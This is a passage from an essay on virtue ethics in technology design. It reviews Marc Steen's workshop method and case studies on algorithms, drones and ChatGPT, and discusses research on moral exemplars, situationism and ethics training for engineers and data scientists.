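The workshops also included no one from outside TNO, so researchers discussed the virtues of operators, police officers and citizens without any of them present. An operator might have told them that balancing speed and care is not the hard part of the job. Steen and colleagues recognise that RED would benefit from including stakeholders, but they left this for later because it raises new questions about power and participation. They also warn that the method could become a shallow exercise, and they rely on the facilitators to prevent this.

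The test therefore supports the fairly limited claim that engineers and designers can get ideas from using questions about virtue in a one-hour meeting. This still matters, because many people would expect a theory from ancient Greece to be the least practical of the four.

### Practitioner virtues and user virtues

Steen's paper with Sand and Van de Poel is about practitioner virtues, but RED's questions direct the team's attention to user virtues.

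This probably makes the discussion easier. A team can turn a user virtue into a requirement for its product, as it began to do with the dashboard, and most people would rather discuss an operator's carefulness than their own. But none of RED's virtue questions would prompt the neighbourhood watch team to discuss the courage its members might have needed to tell the police that their idea had no clear place among police duties.

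Steen and colleagues return to practitioners' virtues at the end of their article and write that a workshop should ideally give participants an opportunity to cultivate virtues themselves. They mention justice and courage, as well as Vallor's flexibility and perspective. A single hour is very little practice for developing a settled disposition, so teams would need to repeat the workshop throughout a project.

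Steen's later writing addresses both kinds of virtue. His first book, *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* (2022), is aimed at practitioners. In a talk of the same name at the Big Data Expo in Utrecht, Steen (2023) presented ethics as a process of three repeated steps, followed by the four perspectives and a RED canvas, using ChatGPT as the example.

In *Alternative perspectives*, an essay for the technology website Computer Weekly, Steen begins with the users. A typical social media app uses notifications, colours, beeps and automatic previews to keep people using it for as long as possible. Someone who only meant to check their email ends up spending half an hour on Facebook or YouTube, which undermines self-control. Such apps also damage honesty, because half-truths and outrage attract attention.

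Steen imagines an app that people pay for. It would ask them what they want to achieve and how many minutes they want to spend, and notify them when the time is up. Before they post something, the app would ask whether they are sure it is true. If a message contains strong language, the app would suggest taking a deep breath first.

These features would probably help some people, but it is less clear that they would make anyone more virtuous. For Vallor, self-control ideally includes wanting the right things. A person who stops scrolling only because a timer goes off may start again on another app. The timer could still help people start learning self-control, if they gradually came to need it less. Steen offers the app as an example and reports no test of it.

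Steen then argues that the people who make such products need justice to prevent an algorithm from spreading discrimination, and courage to express their concerns about side effects. He advises readers to choose a virtue and look for opportunities to act differently from usual, for example by asking an open question, putting up with uncertainty or inviting another colleague to a meeting.

The essay suggests that the two kinds of virtue are connected in a way that RED's questions don't address. Steen thinks the improved app may be possible only if the company also changes its business model. Someone would have to propose that to managers who earn money from advertising, so a product that supports users' self-control may depend on a developer's courage.

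### Algorithms, drones and ChatGPT

Not all of Steen's case studies use virtue ethics. Steen, Timan and van de Poel (2021), in *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness*, examined two Dutch government algorithms using four principles from the European Commission's expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The cases still show where virtue ethics could have been useful.

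One algorithm helps the agency that collects fines decide whom to phone before their debts grow. An unpaid speeding ticket of 100 euros, for example, rises to 150 and then 300. The other algorithm, still experimental at the time, searches five years of police reports for terms such as "psychotic" and "alcohol" and estimates how likely a person is to become violent. Staff may disregard either algorithm's output and use their own judgement, which Steen and colleagues count as respect for the staff's autonomy.

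They also point out that this could change. Staff may learn to accept the algorithm's advice routinely, and an organisation may come to value what its computers can process over what its employees know from experience. A virtue ethicist would describe this as the loss of a good habit. Staff who can no longer tell when to overrule an algorithm gain little from being allowed to do so, so the virtue perspective would have added questions about how they acquire and keep that ability.

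Virtue ethics is one of the four perspectives in two later articles on TNO's list of Steen's publications, one on military drones (2023) and one on ChatGPT (2025). The drone study is a thought experiment. Two soldiers on a fictional United Nations peace mission use an unarmed drone for surveillance, and a tablet helps them interpret what it sees. Steen and his co-authors sketched a different screen for each perspective:

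- The utilitarian screen uses coloured bars to show the expected benefits and risks, for instance to local civilians and to the soldiers' own troops.
- The deontological screen lists duties that may apply, such as protecting civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and lets the soldiers consult a commander.
- The relational screen might show the name and photograph of a hospital's manager and explain that the hospital also distributes food and water.
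- The virtue screen reminds the soldiers of relevant virtues and refers to an exemplar, such as a "Lieutenant Jones" whose conduct on an earlier mission they know from training.

The other three screens give the soldiers information about the decision they face. The virtue perspective added attention to how they learn from one decision to the next, and therefore to training, briefings and debriefings. It may also belong in those settings, because a reminder to be courageous or humble could distract soldiers during an operation, and the name of an exemplar means nothing to a soldier who has not studied the case. The study leaves open whether soldiers could use all four perspectives under pressure.

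Steen and his co-authors also tried to imagine a virtuous drone, which would keep a record of its missions and learn from other drones as people learn from exemplars. They did not take this idea far because they believe morality happens in people, not in machines. They considered it more realistic to design a system that helps its human operators develop virtues.

The ChatGPT article combines the four perspectives with the European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency, accountability and human oversight. Its authors found virtue ethics useful for every requirement except technical robustness and safety, where they thought it had little direct relevance. They also found duty ethics useful for all seven, which did not surprise them because the requirements have much in common with law.

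For human oversight, the consequentialist perspective covered efficiency and job losses, and duty ethics covered dignity and autonomy. Virtue ethics added the question of how to use ChatGPT well. In this account, the mean lies between following ChatGPT slavishly and hesitating to use it at all. People who find it treat ChatGPT as an assistant, examine its output critically and choose what to keep. Like other means, this one doesn't specify exactly where to stop, since a doctor and a novelist would need to check very different things.

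The virtue perspective also changed how the authors thought about privacy. They came to see it as something people need in order to explore ideas and develop their character, as well as a right that companies have a duty to respect.

The article covers the virtues of both users and practitioners. Uncritical use of ChatGPT can weaken a user's honesty and fairness. Developers need justice to notice unfair results, and courage to raise a difficult subject in a project meeting with a full agenda. According to the article, organisations can also help or hinder people in developing such virtues, so the approach is less individualistic than it may seem.

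According to the authors, whose evidence is informal observation, people in industry talk fairly often about consequences and duties, but much less about relationships and virtues. If they are right, the virtue perspective is useful partly because it raises subjects that a team would otherwise skip. The ChatGPT study was a desk exercise in identifying issues and did not include the stakeholder discussions and design decisions that the authors recommend as next steps. In *Ethical perspectives on ChatGPT*, another Computer Weekly essay, Steen presented the same example to a wider audience and summed up virtue ethics as "virtues and living together".

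### Images of AI and a book for citizens

In *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024) criticise the pictures of shiny humanoid robots and floating electronic brains that developers often use to illustrate their work. Such pictures suggest that AI works independently of people and reasons better than they do. According to the ChatGPT article, developers should be humble and honest about what their systems can and cannot do. Using a misleading picture can therefore be a failure of honesty, even if the accompanying text is true.

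Steen has also been planning a book for citizens. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Marc Steen*, he discussed it with experts there during a research fellowship. He wants to give readers a basic understanding of various technologies and encourage them to act as citizens rather than passive consumers, so that they can use technology to promote conviviality, freedom, justice and democracy. The book shares virtue ethics' aim of living well together. Its intended readers are closer to Vallor's audience than to the professionals Steen, Sand and Van de Poel wrote for.

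## Studies of practitioners and of ethics training

Steen and colleagues expect people to become virtuous through practice and by imitating exemplars. These are psychological claims, so experiments and observations of people at work can help test them.

### Admired exemplars

The claim about admiration comes from the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski. In her theory, exemplarism, people can recognise a good person without a definition of virtue. They first admire particular people and then study them to find out what makes them admirable, much as people could point to water before anyone knew its chemical composition. Admiration also makes people want to imitate those they admire. Since people can admire the wrong person, Zagzebski relies on admiration that survives reflection.

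Steen, Sand and Van de Poel think teachers can help students, who often admire someone without knowing exactly which trait they admire and may not know how to develop it themselves. By discussing real or invented cases, such as those of Rachel and Ian, students can compare an exemplar's situation with their own work.

The exemplars from AI include Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and audits algorithms. Others are Virginia Dignum, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Catelijne Muller, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and founded the organisation ALLAI. The historical exemplars are Marie Skłodowska-Curie and Stephanie Kwolek, the chemist whose polymer fibres led to Kevlar.

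These descriptions are too short to teach anyone a virtue. Kevlar body armour has saved many lives, but we can learn little about Kwolek's character from that result. The description of Skłodowska-Curie also contains mistakes. She was born in 1867, not 1903, and Wilhelm Röntgen, not Skłodowska-Curie, discovered X-rays. A teacher would need fuller biographies that cover the person's difficult decisions and failures.

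### Do eminent exemplars motivate people?

The most admirable people may not be the most motivating, because comparing oneself with someone much better can be inspiring but can also cause resentment or make the effort seem pointless. *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in South Korea that tested this idea, using voluntary work as the measure of moral behaviour.

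In the first experiment, they randomly divided 59 undergraduates into three groups. Two groups read the same five stories about student volunteers, except that the hours were attainable in one version and unattainable in the other. One student, for example, tutored disadvantaged children for an hour a week in the attainable version and about fifteen hours in the unattainable one. The third group read news reports. Six weeks later, 54 of the participants reported their recent volunteering. Those who had read the attainable stories had increased their volunteering more than those who had read the news. The two story groups did not differ significantly in the main analysis, but another analysis, which looked only at whether people volunteered at all, favoured the attainable stories.

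The second experiment took place in four classes at a middle school in Seoul, where 107 of 111 pupils completed both surveys. In eight weekly lessons, two classes discussed the good deeds of people close to them, such as friends, relatives and teachers. The other two discussed famous figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King. The pupils found the two kinds of exemplar equally excellent, but thought the people close to them were easier to imitate. Twelve weeks after the first survey, the classes that had discussed familiar people were volunteering more than the others, after adjusting for earlier volunteering. The effect was modest, and the two groups did not differ in how much they intended to volunteer.

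All the classes discussed exemplars of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether the famous figures did any good or harm. Familiar people are both easier to imitate and more like the pupils, and either difference could explain why they worked better.

In *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality?*, Han, Workman and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two explanations. They first asked 100 students at Calvin University in Michigan to read about either a recent graduate or a famous figure. The graduates had founded a non-profit organisation or taken a job in a poorer school district. Students who read about them gave an average inspiration rating of 5.9 out of 9, compared with 5.2 for those who read about Rosa Parks or Nelson Mandela. However, each student read about either a graduate of their own gender or a famous figure of the other gender, which may explain part of the difference.

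The researchers then gave 26 short stories each to 401 online workers and 218 students in Alabama. They varied how similar the exemplar was to the reader and, separately, how much the exemplar sacrificed to do the good deed. The type of story did not significantly affect how much people offered to charity or how many hours they planned to volunteer. But participants who felt more similar to the exemplars also felt more uplifted, and those who felt more uplifted tended to increase their plans to volunteer. The size of the sacrifice had no comparable effect. These links rest on participants' own ratings, so they do not prove that feeling similar to an exemplar causes people to do more.

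A data scientist may find Dignum relatable as a fellow computer scientist, but few data scientists advise the European Commission. The experiments suggest that a colleague who persuaded a manager to postpone a release might be a more useful exemplar. Eminent people may still help students understand what a virtue is, and the experiments do not show that teachers should drop them. Volunteering also differs from challenging an employer, which can lead to dismissal.

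### Situationism

Even people who want to do the right thing may fail to do it under pressure. Situationism is the claim that circumstances explain behaviour better than stable character traits do. In a 1973 study, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was in fact working for the researchers.

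Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who thought they were just on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

If being late has such a large effect, teaching engineers to care about users may achieve little when their team is about to miss a deadline. Virtue ethicists have several replies:

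- The students who were late had a conflict of duties, because other people were waiting for them. They may have cared about the man and still thought they had to hurry.
- One afternoon is not enough to tell whether someone has a settled disposition, or what reasons and feelings lie behind what they did.
- Full virtue is rare, so virtue ethicists should expect most people to fail such a test.

The first reply is plausible, but people who work on technology face the same conflict whenever a deadline approaches. The second is a fair criticism of any single experiment, but to answer situationism fully, researchers would have to follow people through many situations. The third protects the theory but makes it less useful, because most project teams will then consist of people who are not fully virtuous.

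Rebera (2023), in *'Doing' technology ethics*, raised this last problem in a largely favourable review of Steen's book *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech*. He criticised Steen for omitting situationism and the objection that virtues are rare and hard to attain. Steen had suggested that readers who find the word "virtue" archaic think of virtues as "superpowers", and Rebera asked whether striving for superpowers is realistic. He also saw no clear reason why people with half-developed virtues should be guided by them rather than by consequences, duties or rights.

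Steen can answer that he recommends all of these perspectives and never asks readers to rely on virtue alone. But that answer makes virtue ethics one aid among several, and he would still need to show what it adds for people whose virtues are incomplete.

### Training through practice

Knowing about ethics does not seem to be enough to make people act well. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) cites Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), who found that ethics professors behave no better than other academics, and McNamara and colleagues (2018), who found that a professional code of ethics had no significant effect on software developers' decisions. These findings are a reason to look for alternatives to lectures and codes, but they do not show that practice works better.

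Most courses leave too little time for practice. Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024), in *Character Comes from Practice*, propose training based on virtue theory for data scientists. They consider virtues the ideal, but think the short modules available for research ethics can develop only superficial abilities, or "proto-virtues".

Training at work can use real decisions. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe workshops they ran at Google. They define moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine alternatives. They work with whole teams because an engineer who has taken an ethics course may still be unable to persuade colleagues. A norm can survive even when most people privately disagree with it, if each thinks the others support it.

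The workshops have four steps:

1. Team members say which values motivate their work and where those values conflict.
2. They role-play a scenario set five or ten years in the future, when their technology has had unexpected effects. They also consider the needs of different groups and possible harms.
3. They use ideas from several moral theories to discuss a conflict between values and try to agree on a solution.
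4. They choose areas to work on, which the facilitators help them turn into objectives for the team's planning documents.

Lange and colleagues want engineers to see ethics as part of their job. They report more than 50 workshops over two years in one part of the paper and more than 40 in another. They say that participants became more aware of what they did not know and better able to spot risks, but this is the impression of people who helped to run or support the programme. They explicitly leave whether the programme works to other research, and the paper contains no measurements of character, attitudes or project decisions. The teams write down objectives, so a later study could at least check whether they met them.

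A method called Socio-Technical Integration Research involves more sustained practice. A researcher visits engineers or scientists at work and regularly discusses their current decisions with them. The researcher asks what they are doing, why they are doing it, how else they could do it and who might care, but does not push them to change anything.

Poznic and Fisher (2021), in *The Integrative Expert*, draw on earlier studies of such conversations and describe three typical results. Participants became more aware of their own assumptions, discussed values in more depth, and made practical changes to their projects. Poznic and Fisher associate these results with curiosity, care and creativity respectively.

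This is better evidence than the Google paper's, because the earlier studies recorded changes in how participants thought and what they did. But Poznic and Fisher do not say how many laboratories or participants were involved, and they infer the virtues from the changes instead of measuring character. If the only evidence of an engineer's creativity is a new solution, that evidence cannot show that creativity caused the solution. The effect may also fade when the researcher stops visiting.

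They also use a thought experiment to argue that creativity matters for responsibility. Two engineers, Wernher van Red and Walda van Green, are equally caring and curious, but only van Green is creative. She imagines a harmful use of the technology that van Red overlooks, and designs a different version. The story is invented, so it does not add to the evidence, but it usefully corrects the lists in the 2021 paper by Steen and colleagues, which put creativity on the innovation side. Van Green needs creativity to prevent harm.

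### What stops people from acting

Ordinary technical work involves choices that require practical wisdom. In *The virtuous smart city*, Lähteenoja and Karhu (2023) studied two City of Helsinki projects by interviewing one data scientist three times, for about 90 minutes each time. One project aimed to improve services for the long-term unemployed. The other classified events so that small organisers would be as visible as those with large marketing budgets.

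The authors matched the data scientist's choices to Vallor's virtues. For example, a statistical model can fit its data so closely that it fails on new cases, or so loosely that it misses the main pattern. They treated the right fit as a mean between these extremes and connected it with honesty and humility. Similarly, the data scientist has to anonymise personal data enough to protect people without making it useless.

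These examples show how virtue ethics can describe technical decisions, but not that it improves them, especially since Lähteenoja and Karhu, who used to work for the city, supplied the virtues themselves. They also acknowledge that an institution can prevent people from doing what they think is right.

Studies of technology workers suggest that this is a common problem. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees from five continents. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and privacy. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to solve it, partly because of insecure personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that ethics programmes should help workers build collective power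 as well as notice problems.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that even technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development met such obstacles. These workers struggled to make ethics a priority when everyone was focused on product launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Raising concerns therefore carried considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

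Both studies rely largely on what workers said about their own experience, and neither measured the workers' virtues. They are still relevant to the 2021 paper, which gives speaking up and whistleblowing as examples of courage. The same act requires much more courage from someone who could easily lose their job than from a secure senior colleague. A company that relies on courage may therefore place the heaviest burden on the people with the least power.

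Rebera makes a similar objection to Steen's book. Steen tells readers they can allocate budgets to ethical design methods, but many of them control no budget. Contracts and grant proposals often fix a project's results in advance, and by the time someone discovers a problem, the organisation may have invested too much to change direction. Steen also writes that greater knowledge brings greater responsibility, which is awkward for readers who have learned a lot from the book but have little authority. Rebera credits Steen with acknowledging such difficulties but wanted more examples of how to deal with them.

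In his later writing, Steen keeps the 2021 paper's view that virtue also serves society. According to Rebera, Steen's book defines flourishing as "living well together", and Steen's essay for Computer Weekly links ethics to social and power dynamics. But this does not solve the practical problem that a developer who cares deeply about society may still be unable to delay a release.

### AI virtues and changes in organisations

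More recent work still looks for ways to develop individual judgement. In *Coding with character*, an article from Tilburg University, Keymolen (2026) argues that data scientists need "techno-moral competences" as laws such as the EU AI Act require them to put ethical principles into practice. Keymolen draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea of "unselfing", turning attention away from oneself in order to see other people and things more justly. For instance, a developer who takes a complaint about an algorithm as a personal attack could try to consider the complainant's situation.

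Keymolen also uses post-phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how technologies shape people's perception of the world. A data scientist who knows people only through a dataset may overlook what it leaves out. In the 2021 paper, practical wisdom mainly selects and balances virtues. The point about perception adds to that account, because people can balance only the considerations they have noticed. The article is theoretical, and its strategies for data scientists still need testing.

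Hagendorff pays more attention to the obstacles. He grouped the principles in existing AI ethics guidelines and derived four basic virtues from them. He then added two second-order virtues, which help people act on the other four.

| Virtue | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Justice | Motivate people to prevent discrimination and use AI only where it is fair to do so |
| Honesty | Make people open about data, methods and mistakes |
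| Responsibility | Make people feel accountable even when many others contribute to a system |
| Care | Motivate people to prevent harm and meet others' needs |
| Prudence | Help people recognise their own biases and excuses |
| Fortitude | Help people resist pressure from circumstances, colleagues and superiors |

Prudence is another name for practical wisdom, but Hagendorff uses it mainly to mean self-knowledge, such as recognising that people tend to favour their own group and overestimate how ethical they are. Fortitude is his answer to situationism, but pressure could weaken fortitude too. If being late can stop a compassionate person from helping, it may also stop a brave person from speaking up.

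His organisational measures avoid this difficulty because they change the situation itself. They include reducing stress and time pressure, choosing managers who set a good example, building a caring workplace culture, hiring more women and welcoming outside criticism. He also suggests measures for individuals, such as discussion groups and public commitments. He warns against relying on rewards and penalties, because people may treat a fine as a price worth paying or resist rules that restrict their freedom.

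Hagendorff bases these proposals on existing psychology and did not test them together in an AI company. When other laboratories repeated experiments from that research on how thoughts of money or a lack of mental energy influence behaviour, they often found little or no effect. Reducing time pressure has separate support from Darley and Batson's results. But a developer can rarely change a release schedule alone, so this measure depends on managers being willing to give their teams more time.
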